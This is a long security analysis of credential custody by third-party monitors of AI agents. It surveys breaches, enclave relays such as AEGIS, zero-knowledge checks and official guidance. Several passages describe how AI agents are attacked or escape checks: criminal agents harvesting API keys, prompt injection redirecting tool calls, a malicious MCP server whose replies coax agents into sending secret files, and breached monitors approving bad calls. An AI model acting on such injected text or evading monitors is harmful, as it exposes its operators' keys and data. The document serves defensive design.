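Attackers do look for gateways like these. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, Amazon recorded the activity of AI agents that criminals ran with ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool. Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, explains that the evidence came from decoy servers made to look like services that run language models. The agents used the decoys as ordinary model providers, sending them instructions and records of earlier work. Like the customers of bad routers, the criminals sent this data to an intermediary they hadn't checked.

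In the largest campaign, the agents searched for internet-accessible AI software, took the provider keys it stored, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. Keys from the pool then paid for the language models that ran the search. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) lists LiteLLM and One API among the gateways that Amazon named. Most of the methods were ordinary, such as trying default passwords and looking for management pages without a login. The agents graded their finds as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a working key, and level 3 for a measurable gain, such as readable data or money to spend.

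The records named hundreds of targets, but Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the agents hadn't necessarily broken into all of them. Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to groups linked to China.

The risk again came from storing credentials. A gateway with no stored keys would have been of little use to this campaign, though one that still relayed prompts might have attracted other criminals. Zero custody wouldn't have protected keys that companies had left in public web pages or configuration files, which the agents also searched.

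Amazon's broader figures suggest that such searches are becoming more common. According to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026), attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against all other technology rose by 80%. Half of Amazon's new decoys received their first contact within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024. These figures come from decoys, and a single attacker with an automated tool can make many attempts, so they are weak evidence of how many companies lost keys.

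Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an apparently autonomous agent that found a decoy MCP server offering cloud credentials. The agent picked out the right tool in 348 milliseconds and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in less than 13 minutes. Credentials that expire after ten minutes would still have been useful to an attacker that fast.

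### Salesloft Drift and stolen integration tokens

The largest case involves tokens for business software rather than keys for language models. Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that talks to visitors on a company's website. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so that it could exchange information with their sales teams. To connect it, they approved an OAuth token for Drift.

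In August 2025, an attacker stole those tokens and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team dated the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August and said it might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft said the attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and later got into Drift's cloud environment, where the tokens were.

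The attack worked because Drift stored credentials. Salesforce accepted the tokens as Drift's, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce or a password from any customer. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which cut off access for every customer at once. That is an advantage of tokens tied to one application, but by then the attacker had been copying data for nearly two weeks.

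Much of the stolen data was text from support cases. Google found that the attacker searched it for passwords and cloud keys, because customers often paste these into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in the data and replaced them. Stealing one kind of credential could therefore have given the attacker others.

If Drift had held no Salesforce tokens, the same break-in would have exposed website conversations but not Salesforce records. Customers would have had to move the information themselves, perhaps with a small program that copied new sales leads from Drift into Salesforce. An easier option was a token that could add leads but not read support cases. Trend Micro, writing about a breach in April 2026, recommends treating every application with OAuth access as an outside vendor and planning for a break-in at the provider.

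A security monitor with an OAuth token for the shop's helpdesk would be in the same position as Drift. Even if the token were read-only, a thief could use it to steal the helpdesk's data.

### Mixpanel had no keys to lose

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems after a text-message phishing attack and copied a file about OpenAI's customers, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Confirms Mixpanel Breach Exposed Names, Emails Of Some API Users* (2025).

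Shrivastava (2025) summarises OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*. The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, referring websites and account identifiers. It contained no API keys, passwords, prompts or records of API requests. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing, but told them they didn't need to replace their keys.

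The breach exposed content that Mixpanel could read, in this case information about visits to a website. Mixpanel had no API keys, so the thief couldn't spend anyone's money directly. OpenCode's customers, by contrast, had to replace their keys after some had already received large bills. But the list stolen from Mixpanel identified people who probably had valuable keys and included their contact details. If one of them answered a convincing fake message from OpenAI, the thief could still get a key.

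OpenAI's customers lost little in the Mixpanel breach because Mixpanel held none of their credentials and received little data from OpenAI. A similar breach of a security monitor that reads tickets, conversations and tool results would expose much more, even if the monitor held no credentials.

The attacker copied a stored file, but changing the analytics script might have let them collect new API keys, depending on how OpenAI had built its page for managing keys. Web analytics usually relies on a script in the customer's pages that can often read what they display, and a key-management page displays each new key at least once. This would have been a smaller version of the LiteLLM attack, in which software stole secrets that nobody had given it.

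### An analytics provider's breach that exposed tokens

Analytics companies sometimes hold credentials. In August 2026, Kilo Code, a coding-agent company that Anaconda had recently acquired, learned of a security incident at Metabase, whose software it used to analyse user data. Anaconda (2026) reported that the incident had exposed the Slack access tokens of a small number of people who used Kilo's Slack bot. Kilo cancelled the tokens and contacted the users, who had to reconnect the bot.

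Analysing how people use a product doesn't require a working Slack token. The tokens were probably in a database that Kilo had connected to Metabase for other reasons. If so, Kilo could have protected them by giving Metabase a copy of the data without the tokens, and its analysis would have been just as good.

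## Inspection and relaying in hardware enclaves or under encryption

A zero-custody monitor can still expose the tickets and messages it reads, and the shop must trust the monitoring company when it says its staff don't look at them. Researchers have tried to remove the need for this trust by either running the intermediary's program in hardware that its operator can't look into or checking traffic that stays encrypted.

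### Programs that their operators can't look into

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. Remote attestation lets an outsider find out which program is running in the enclave. The hardware hashes the program it loaded and signs a statement containing this hash, called the measurement. The program can add a few bytes of its own to the statement, such as a hash of its TLS certificate to tie the statement to one connection.

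Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. For that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the attested measurement.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, used attestation to secure model routers, the type of intermediary that altered tool calls in the study of 428 routers. They named their system AEGIS. (It is unrelated to the AEGIS in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which attests how an agent behaves.) If the shop's agent reached its language model through AEGIS, a request would take these steps:

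1. For each release, the operator publishes the relay's source code, signs a record of the build and enters it in a public log that only allows additions.
2. The shop, or a coding agent working for it, reads the code, rebuilds the program and saves the measurement.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the shop's machine, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a signed statement containing its measurement, that number and a hash of its certificate.
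4. The sidecar checks the signature and all three values, and confirms that the enclave isn't in debugging mode. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. Otherwise, it sends the request over a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave passes the shop's router credential to the operator's ordinary server, outside the enclave. That server identifies the shop, chooses one of the operator's accounts with a model provider, and returns the account's credential and the name of a destination.
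7. The enclave looks up the name in a list of addresses built into the measured program. It attaches the credential and sends the request to the provider unchanged.
8. The enclave returns the model's answer unchanged and reports the number of tokens used, so that the operator can bill the shop.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier enclave gateways let customers check the attestation only after sending the request, by which time a dishonest operator could already have the text.

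### Confidentiality and faithful relay

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality as a guessing game in which the operator is the attacker. The operator picks two requests, b₀ and b₁. A hidden coin toss β, which is 0 or 1, decides which one the shop sends. The operator watches everything outside the enclave, then makes a guess, β′. The system keeps requests confidential if

|Pr[β′ = β] − ½| ≤ negl(λ), provided that L(b₀) = L(b₁).

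Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the cryptographic keys, and negl(λ) becomes vanishingly small as λ grows. The operator therefore does almost no better than a coin toss. L is everything the system openly lets the operator observe, and the guarantee covers only pairs of requests for which L is the same.

For faithful relay, let b be the request the shop sends and r the provider's answer. Let b′ be the request that the provider receives, and r′ the answer that the shop accepts. The requirement is

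Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ negl(λ).

The operator can make a request fail, but can't get the shop to accept an altered answer. In the refund example, a malicious router could no longer replace the charge identifier or change 1000 to 10000.

L includes the lengths of the request and answer, their timing, the account and provider, any retries, and the token count. Models usually stream their answers in small pieces, and earlier research reconstructed text from the sizes of encrypted pieces. The operator is well placed to do this because it sees every piece and can train its method on answers from its own accounts. Even without reconstructing any text, it might be able to distinguish an answer that issues a refund from one that refuses. The enclave could pad the pieces to hide their sizes, but the prototype doesn't.

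The mathematical proof also assumes that the program in the enclave leaks nothing beyond L, which is supported by tests and by reading the code. The operator owns the account at the model provider, so the shop should check whether the provider lets account owners view past requests. If so, the operator could read what the enclave had hidden.

### How AEGIS performed

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of this hardware. The researchers tried four attacks on an ordinary router: rewriting a tool call, substituting a malicious software package, making such changes only under chosen conditions, and collecting secrets. All four succeeded on the ordinary router but failed against AEGIS, because the operator never had the readable text. The defence therefore doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

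AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 for 4 MB. A call to a model takes about a second, so the shop would hardly notice the delay.

The part of the program that handles readable text has 851 lines. By a broader count, it has 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative, which also converts requests inside its enclave. To test whether a customer could realistically check so little code, the researchers planted ten faults. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed was a mismatch in the destination address, a serious miss in a program meant to control where text goes. The researchers treat this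 test as a pilot, and a malicious programmer would probably hide a fault more carefully than they did. The 851 lines also exclude the sidecar, the enclave toolkit and the compiler, which must all work correctly too.

The shop therefore no longer has to trust the router's operator with the content, but it does have to trust Amazon, the audited code and the model provider. Researchers have broken other enclave designs by measuring their effects on shared hardware or exploiting processor flaws, and AEGIS excludes such attacks from its guarantees. This is a good trade if the operator is a small, little-known company, but the shop would gain less if the operator were Amazon, because it would still have to trust the operator.

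### Hidden content compared with missing credentials

AEGIS and a zero-custody monitor protect the shop from different losses:

| Service | Credentials the company can use | Can the company read the content? | Does the service inspect the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS router | Its own, for accounts with model providers | No | No |
| Verdict service | None for the shop's tools | Yes | Yes |
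| Credential broker in a vendor's cloud | The shop's | Yes | Sometimes |

A thief who broke into the AEGIS operator's server could run up bills on the operator's accounts but would find no tickets. If someone adapted AEGIS to carry refund requests to Stripe, the operator's server would supply the shop's Stripe key at step 6, and a thief could use that key without reading any refund requests. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting stored credentials so that only the enclave can decrypt them, but they haven't built this.

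AEGIS also can't stop a bad refund. If a prompt injection leads the model to propose one, the enclave faithfully delivers the proposal.

### Putting the monitor inside the enclave

A monitor inside the enclave could read the ticket and the amount without revealing them to the company that runs it. But the shop would have to trust more code: the rules, the software that interprets requests, and perhaps a language model. Vendors also change their rules often as new prompt injections appear. If the rules are part of the measured program, the shop has to check a new measurement after each change.

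The verdict also reveals something about the content. If the enclave allows one request and blocks another of the same length, the operator can tell them apart, so L has to include the verdict. A single allow or block is usually harmless, but whoever writes the rules decides what it reveals. A rule that blocked any refund mentioning a particular customer would let the operator learn when that customer complained, and an alert that quoted the ticket would reveal much more.

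Several systems from 2026 run checks inside enclaves. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an agent and its guardrail (a program that checks what goes in and out) in a Nitro enclave. With each answer, a user can get a signed statement containing the measurement of the guardrail program and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The statement proves that the developer ran the advertised check. In the researchers' tests, users' software detected every altered guardrail, statement and answer.

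The enclave made the agent's answers and the checks 25% to 38% slower, and signing a statement took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but still only $0.19 per hour.

In this design, the developer can see the conversation. The text also leaves the enclave, since the researchers ran the content check on Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside router. The model detected only 54% of the unsafe messages. The missed ones would also have come with a valid proof, so the researchers warn against advertising it as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and learn to get past it.

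*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) places the agent and its monitor in two separate protected virtual machines. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. Every request goes to the monitor's machine, which checks it against the user's policy, attaches a credential if the policy allows it, and keeps a log. Even if the agent takes over its entire machine, it can't read the credentials or change the policy.

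Airlock is a credential broker that runs in an enclave. If a monitoring company hosted it, Airlock would hold the shop's Stripe key, but the company couldn't read the key. The company could still use the key indirectly if it could change the policy or instruct the agent, so it would have zero custody only if the shop alone controlled the policy and the agent's instructions.

Airlock's network policy only limits which addresses the agent can reach, so it can't stop a bad refund. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from their guarantees. The shop also has to trust much more code than with AEGIS, including a whole operating system kernel, the policy software and modified firmware. On a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware, network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, though this matters little for a request as small as a refund.

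A third system, Omega, evaluates written rules inside an enclave before each tool call, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field. It runs on protected AMD processors and Nvidia chips.

None of these is quite the outside monitor the shop would want, one that reads tickets, judges them with a language model and keeps them from its own operator. The parts exist, however. Xie and colleagues list several services, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, that run models in attested hardware. A monitor in an enclave could send tickets to such a model after checking its attestation.

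### Matching keywords in encrypted traffic

Companies had a similar problem with network security before they had AI agents. Their monitors needed to read employees' traffic, and decrypting it at a proxy often weakened TLS. Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015), in *BlindBox*, designed a monitor that looks for suspicious keywords without decrypting the traffic:

1. The sender and receiver set up an encrypted connection and derive an extra key, k, which the monitor never learns.
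2. Through a cryptographic exchange with both of them, the monitor gets its keywords encrypted under k. The sender and receiver don't learn the keywords.
3. The sender cuts its text into short pieces, encrypts each one using k, and sends them alongside the ordinary encrypted traffic.
4. The monitor compares the encrypted pieces with its encrypted keywords. If they match, it knows which keyword appeared and where, but learns almost nothing about the rest of the text.

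For rules that need more than keyword matching, BlindBox has a second mode, in which a match lets the monitor decrypt the whole connection. With each piece of text t, the sender includes the value c = E(t) ⊕ K, where K is the connection's key, E(t) is a fresh encryption of t, and ⊕ is XOR, which cancels out when applied twice with the same value. The monitor can compute E(t), and so recover K = c ⊕ E(t), only if it has a keyword that matches t.

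Single keywords were enough to apply every rule in a parental filter, but at most 5% of the rules in four sets used to detect network attacks. Combinations of keywords covered 29% to 67% of the attack rules, and the decrypting mode covered all of them. The main delay came from the exchange in step 2, which took 0.65 seconds for ten keywords and 97 seconds for 3,000 rules, compared with 0.07 seconds to set up an ordinary connection. *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to prepare the hidden rules.

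BlindBox would be a poor fit for the shop. Stripe would have to support the protocol, because both ends of the connection take part. Keywords can't express "no more than $50" without listing every permitted amount. A rule that looked for the prefix of a Stripe key would match every genuine refund request, and in the decrypting mode each match would let the monitor read the key.

BlindBox also relies on a separate, trusted organisation to write the rules. A security vendor typically supplies both the rules and the monitor, but Sherry and colleagues warn against using BlindBox if an attacker could control both, because the attacker could then search for any word.

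### Proving that hidden traffic obeys a rule

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2022) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a network enforce rules on traffic it can't read. The sender downloads the rules, encrypts its message as usual and attaches a proof that the message complies. The monitor checks the proof and forwards the encrypted message. The receiving server needs no changes and has no information about the monitor.

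The hard part was stopping the sender from encrypting one message and proving something about another. In modern TLS, a sender can construct encrypted data that decrypts to different messages under different keys. The proof therefore has to show that the key is the one from this connection's opening exchange, that the relevant part of the message is where the sender claims, and that this part satisfies the rule.

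Each proof is 128 bytes long, and the monitor can check it in 2 to 5 milliseconds. Creating one takes about 14 seconds when a connection opens, then 3 to 8 seconds for each further message that needs a proof. The sender also has to store hundreds of megabytes of data. *Zombie*, by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, later moved most of this work to idle periods between requests.

Those speeds are too slow for ordinary web browsing, but the shop issues only one refund every 86 seconds on average. If proving that a refund was under $50 took about as long, one computer could keep up, and the outside monitor would never see the amount, the customer or the Stripe key. No one in this field seems to have built such a check for payments. Grubbs and colleagues tested rules about website lookups and types of traffic, and left malware scanning to future work. Their proofs also cover only what the client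 sends, so the monitor couldn't use them to check replies for prompt injections.

### Proofs about a single number

Proofs become much faster when they concern one number instead of a whole encrypted message. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes a gateway through which one agent can prove to another that a private amount is within a limit. For a refund of v cents with a limit of 5000, it would work as follows:

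1. The agent's software publishes a commitment, C = vG + rH. G and H are fixed public values in a mathematical group, and r is a random number. C hides v completely, but the software can't later claim that it stands for a different amount.
2. The verifier computes 5000·G − C, which is a commitment to 5000 − v. It can do this without knowing v.
3. The software proves that v and 5000 − v are both between 0 and 2³².

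The two hidden numbers for the $10 refund are 1000 and 4000, and both pass. For a $100 refund, the second number would be −5000. The group's arithmetic would wrap that round to an enormous positive number, so the software couldn't produce a valid proof.

A proof for one 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and occupied 608 bytes. A limit requires two of these statements, which can share one proof, but the figures for the full check are probably somewhat higher.

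The company's policy team signs each limit, so a manipulated agent can't register a looser one. Each proof is tied to one request, so an attacker can't reuse it. The prototype passed all 11 of Gopalakrishna's attack tests, including 2,000 attempts at forgery. These tests mainly check the software, since the security depends on established mathematics. An observer can still see which rule an agent used and when.

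### Whether the number is true

The proof shows that the committed number is under the limit, but not that it is the real amount. A compromised agent program could commit to $10, obtain approval and then send Stripe a $400 refund. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the overhead of the proofs.

He prefers to create the proof next to the database that holds the real value. To show an outsider that this happened, he combines the proof with an attestation. The enclave's signed statement includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and the request, and the proof includes a hash of that statement, so an attacker can't replace either one. He tested this with a simulated attestation service whose secret anyone can derive, so the tests show that the steps fit together but provide no evidence of security on real hardware. The enclave also needs its own encrypted connection to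 the database, because the host machine could otherwise feed it false numbers.

Even with these measures, the agent's action may differ from the one approved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a proof that links an agent, a request, its circumstances and a policy. They stress that proof of authorisation does not show what the agent then did, and leave how to link the two as an open problem.

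The shop's own server could close this gap much as it would with a signed verdict, by recomputing C from r and the real refund amount and comparing it with the commitment that the monitor approved. But a server that has the amount can also compare it with $50 directly. The proof is worthwhile only if someone outside the shop, such as an insurer, needs to confirm that refunds stayed within the limit without seeing them.

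### Judging what a request means

Most of what a good monitor does is harder to prove than a limit. Nobody knows how to write an exact formula for spotting a ticket that falsely claims a supervisor's approval. Gopalakrishna accepts that such judgements don't reduce cleanly to the statements his system can prove.

One alternative is to have a language model make the judgement and then prove that it ran correctly. Proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, reportedly takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, a thousand refunds a day would take 250 hours of proving, or 11 machines working around the clock, and each customer would wait at least 15 minutes. A system called NiyamAI allows a tool call only with a proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. It keeps the model's internals secret, but not the content of the call.

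Such a proof, like a signed statement from an enclave, would still be valid if a well-written ticket fooled the model. An enclave gives the shop the same assurance without the 15-minute wait, if the shop trusts the hardware. Enclaves are therefore the more practical way to hide tickets from the operator of a monitor that has to understand them, while proofs suit checks against fixed limits and lists.

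## The argument for keeping credentials from third-party monitors, attacker by attacker

The case for withholding credentials from an outside monitor rests on four premises:

1. Attackers will sometimes break into an outside monitor, or its operator will be dishonest.
2. The harm they can do grows with the credentials the monitor holds.
3. The monitor can do its work without those credentials.
4. Withholding them costs the customer less than the harm it avoids.

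If all four premises hold, the shop should send a monitoring company descriptions of its refunds and keep the Stripe key to itself. The premises about break-ins and harm are well supported. A monitor can judge individual calls without keys, but it is less able to investigate or stop an attack. The burden of withholding keys depends mostly on whether the customer would have to start running a broker.

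### Break-ins and dishonest operators

OpenCode, Salesloft and the makers of Trivy all lost control of systems that customers trusted. Kenney and colleagues cite an older case involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, it disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that developers had stored with it, and advised them to replace their keys. None of these companies was monitoring AI agents, but a monitoring company also collects many customers' data in one place.

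Researchers disagree about whether to plan for a compromised monitor. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists "untrusted guardrail services" among supply-chain risks. Errico and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a monitor's logs can hide a compromised agent. But Khan and Syed (2026) assume in *Agent-ZTA* that the components that make and enforce decisions are trustworthy, and they exclude attackers who control them. This assumption is reasonable for a company that runs those components itself, but the resulting security guarantees don't cover a breached outside monitor.

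One objection is that a security vendor probably protects a key better than a shop does. This supports using an outside broker that replaces the shop's copies, but not giving a monitor an extra copy. Suppose the shop has a 5% chance of losing its key in a given year, the vendor has a 1% chance, and the risks are independent. If both hold the key, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. If only the vendor holds it, the chance is 1%.

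### How credentials add to the harm

An attacker who breaks into a monitor can use any keys stored there to take actions, and often to fetch data that the monitor never received. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar problem in MCP servers, where an attacker who takes over one server gets the combined permissions of all its tools. A monitor that stored keys for every tool it watched would have the same weakness. Truto, which writes about software integrations, gives an example from April 2026. A Vercel employee had granted broad OAuth permissions to Context.ai, an AI vendor, and attackers used them to move from Context.ai into Vercel's internal systems.

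If a monitor already reads certain content, giving it a key can only add to what a thief could do. Stolen content can still be worse than stolen keys, because a company can cancel a key in minutes but can't take back medical records. A breach of a broker that holds keys to a hotel-booking service and logs no content may do less harm than a breach of a verdict service that reads a hospital's messages. But that comparison is between two different monitors, so it is a good reason to limit the content a monitor reads as well as to withhold keys.

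The number of keys matters less than their permissions. One key that can trigger payouts may be worth more to a thief than fifty that can only read order histories.

### Jobs that seem to need a key

A monitor can judge a refund from a description, but without a key it is harder to force the agent to comply, look up the state of an account, or cut off access.

Giving the monitor a copy of the Stripe key wouldn't stop an agent program from ignoring the monitor's verdict, because the agent could still use its own copy. The shop's own server can enforce the verdict if it holds the only key. Enforcement is harder in a company where employees connect their own agents to tools, since no single server makes the calls. Errico and colleagues recommend a central gateway that also manages credentials, but the company can run that gateway itself.

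A stronger objection is that the monitor may need to look up account state, such as how many refunds a customer received last month. It could look this up in Stripe if it had a key, but otherwise it depends on the shop to include the history in each query. The shop's server should fetch the history rather than the agent, because a misled agent might leave out some of the refunds.

This works for questions that somebody anticipated, but investigators often don't know which records they will need. Commercial products often solve this problem by collecting credentials. According to Okta's *Threat Research*, customers who want Microsoft's Security Copilot to query other security products, such as Splunk, have to give it passwords, API keys or OAuth client details, which Microsoft stores on its servers. A reasonable compromise is a read-only token that the customer issues for one investigation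 and revokes afterwards. The monitor would not be zero-custody during the investigation, but a thief who broke in at any other time would find no working token.

Suppose the monitor detects at 3 a.m. that the agent has sent the Stripe key to a stranger. Blocking the agent's next call won't stop the stranger, so somebody has to cancel the key at Stripe. The monitor can't do this itself, but it can send a signed request to a small program on the shop's server that can. This design would fit the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, which recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A thief who broke into the monitor could use the program to stop all refunds, but not to issue any.

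### Keys left with the agent

The most serious objection to keeping credentials from the monitor is that something else must hold them, and that may be the agent, which constantly reads messages from strangers. Agents still commonly hold credentials, according to both Ganesan and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

Kenney and colleagues estimate that moving keys from the agent to a vault lowers the risk score for indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, and the score for reuse of stolen long-lived tokens from 20 to 8. The researchers assigned these scores themselves rather than measuring the risks, and their own product takes this approach, but it is plausible that moving the keys reduces both risks.

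A customer-run broker answers the objection because it keeps the key from both the agent and the monitor. If the customer can't run one, the objection still applies, and the customer has to judge whether an attacker is more likely to get the key from the agent or from the outside company.

If the outside company loses a shop's keys, it makes little direct difference to that shop whether the company loses 499 other shops' keys too. An insurer that covered many of these shops would have to pay for all their losses at once, so it would have more reason than any one shop to discourage storing keys with the same company.

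### Whether withholding is worth the cost

Let v be the chance of a break-in at the vendor in a given year, L the extra loss if the vendor holds the customer's keys, and C the yearly cost of working without giving it those keys. On average, withholding them pays if

C < v × L.

In the earlier invented example, a thief with a permanent refund key took $345,600 in 12 hours. If v is 1%, avoiding that loss is worth $3,456 a year.

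If the shop's server already holds the key and calls Stripe, connecting it to a verdict service costs little more than connecting it to any other monitor, so C is close to zero and the shop should keep the key. If the shop would have to build and staff a broker, C could easily exceed $3,456. In that case, restricting the key at Stripe, or having Stripe require approval for refunds, would probably be better value.

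The answer depends on the keys, because L could be hundreds of times larger for a company whose agents can reach payroll or a production database. The formula also equates a rare large loss with a small yearly cost. A shop that would go bankrupt after losing $345,600 should be willing to pay more than $3,456 a year to avoid it.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance supports the premises of this argument more clearly than its conclusion. Neither the joint guidance nor the documents on agents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) state whether an outside monitor may hold its customers' keys.

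The joint guidance describes a scenario close to the refund example, in which a company gives an outside scheduling component broad access to a support system, and the agent relies on old permission decisions instead of checking each request. An attacker who compromises the component can then use account-management functions and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, a policy decision for every request, and several independent monitoring systems. A monitor that holds the agents' keys fits poorly with this advice, though the agencies don't draw that conclusion. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which may rule out refunds.

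The NSA comes closest to taking a side. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations* (2026), it warns that proxies that inspect MCP traffic are still maturing and "should be used with caution, especially when handling sensitive data". The warning is about immature software and sensitive content rather than stored keys. The NSA also recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections, so it doesn't object to in-path monitors in general. For private data, it prefers companies to run MCP servers locally.

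Some of the advice increases what a monitor can read. The joint guidance recommends monitoring agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs, and the NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of every call. A company that followed both recommendations through an outside vendor would give that vendor a record of nearly everything its agents did. The company could avoid this by keeping the full logs itself and sending the vendor only the data needed for each check.

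NIST's *Back to the Future* criticises shared credentials and permanent keys, and recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. It also mentions DPoP and AuthZEN, the latter a standard interface for querying a separate decision service. AuthZEN would suit a verdict service, but a separate service does not have to belong to another company. NIST gives more detailed advice in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), which is still a draft.

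The OpenID Foundation, a standards organisation, is more favourable to gateways. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the foundation's threat-modelling group recommends a gateway that checks each tool call and issues a narrow token for it. The group wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. The group doesn't propose that another company run the gateway.

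In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to give AI agents only the permissions their approved tasks require. A monitor that used a language model and customers' keys to investigate alerts would also be an agent, so the advice would apply to it.

### Five designs against five attackers

The table applies when an outside company runs the monitor, the keys are ordinary bearer credentials, and network rules stop the agent from bypassing the monitor or broker. With a verdict service or an in-path monitor, the agent program holds the keys. The in-path monitor decrypts traffic. The outside broker also checks the calls it makes. The enclave relay carries messages between the agent and its language model, as AEGIS does.

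| Design | Injected text | Breached monitor | Dishonest operator | Malicious tool server | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict service | May block a bad call, but the agent can leak its key | Thief reads descriptions and approves bad calls | Can misuse the content | Checks the planned call, not what the server does next | Calls stop or go unchecked |
| In-path monitor | May block a bad call or a leaked key | Thief copies keys in use and alters calls | Can keep keys it promised to discard | Can scan the server's replies | Calls stop |
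| Monitor before a customer-run broker | May block a bad call; the agent has no key to leak | Thief reads traffic and sends calls within the broker's rules | Has the same powers, but the customer's logs record each call | Can scan replies | Calls stop until the customer bypasses the monitor |
| Outside broker | May block a bad call; the agent has no key to leak | Thief can use or copy every stored key | Can use the keys at any time | Can scan replies | Calls stop unless the customer has other keys |
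| Enclave relay | No protection | Thief can block messages but not read or change them | Attestation reveals a changed program | No protection | Agents lose this route to the model |

No design reliably stops injected text. *When Agents Handle Secrets* points out that such text can redirect an agent's tool calls without getting past any login. A broker keeps the key from leaking but not from being misused, so the broker proposed in *Caging the Agents* also limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

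An attacker who compromises a decrypting in-path monitor can copy a key and then act without the agent's help. If the monitor is a verdict service instead, the attacker still needs the agent to propose a bad call.

A customer is unlikely to notice if an in-path operator keeps keys it promised to discard. The customer could send a planted key through the monitor and watch whether anyone uses it, but a patient operator could wait before using it. If the customer runs the broker, it has its own record of every call, which the operator can't edit.

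Malicious tool servers are hard to detect because the agent's call can be harmless. Errico and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that was downloaded 1,500 times a week. In September 2025, an update made the server secretly copy every email to an attacker. The calls passing through a monitor between the agent and the server would have shown only the intended recipients. Catching the extra recipient would have required a check between the server and Postmark. A company's broker could have done that check if the server had run on the company's network with only a placeholder credential.

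Such a server can also attack through its replies. The same researchers built a test server that responded to feedback by asking the agent for the exact contents of files that often hold secrets, presenting the request as company policy. An in-path monitor could scan that reply before the model read it. A verdict service connected like the ones in Copilot Studio would receive the reply only when the agent planned its next call. If the agent then sent the files, a customer with a broker might lose only placeholders, as long as no real keys were left on the machine.

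During an outage, a customer that runs its own broker can temporarily connect its agents directly to that broker and rely on its rules. A customer of an outside broker may have no working keys, because it deleted its own copies to make the arrangement safer. It would then have to create new keys at each service.

### Forty agents and a 24-hour breach

Suppose a company runs 40 agents with five credentials each, or 200 in total. Over 24 hours, each agent uses only three of its credentials, each once every ten minutes, which makes 40 × 3 × 144 = 17,280 calls. A thief controls the outside monitor for the same 24 hours. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that the text of the calls contains no secrets.

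With ten-minute tokens, each call carries a new token, and the agents renew tokens without going through the monitor. With an outside broker, the customer's own service issues the tokens at the broker's request.

| Design | Permanent keys exposed | Ten-minute tokens exposed | Calls the thief can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict service | 0 | 0 | 17,280 descriptions |
| In-path monitor | 120 | 17,280, at most 120 valid at once | 17,280 requests and replies |
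| Monitor before a customer-run broker | 0, but 120 placeholders | 0, but the placeholders remain | 17,280 requests and replies |
| Outside broker | 200 | Up to 28,800, at most 200 valid at once | 17,280 requests and replies |
| Enclave relay | 0 | 0 | None |

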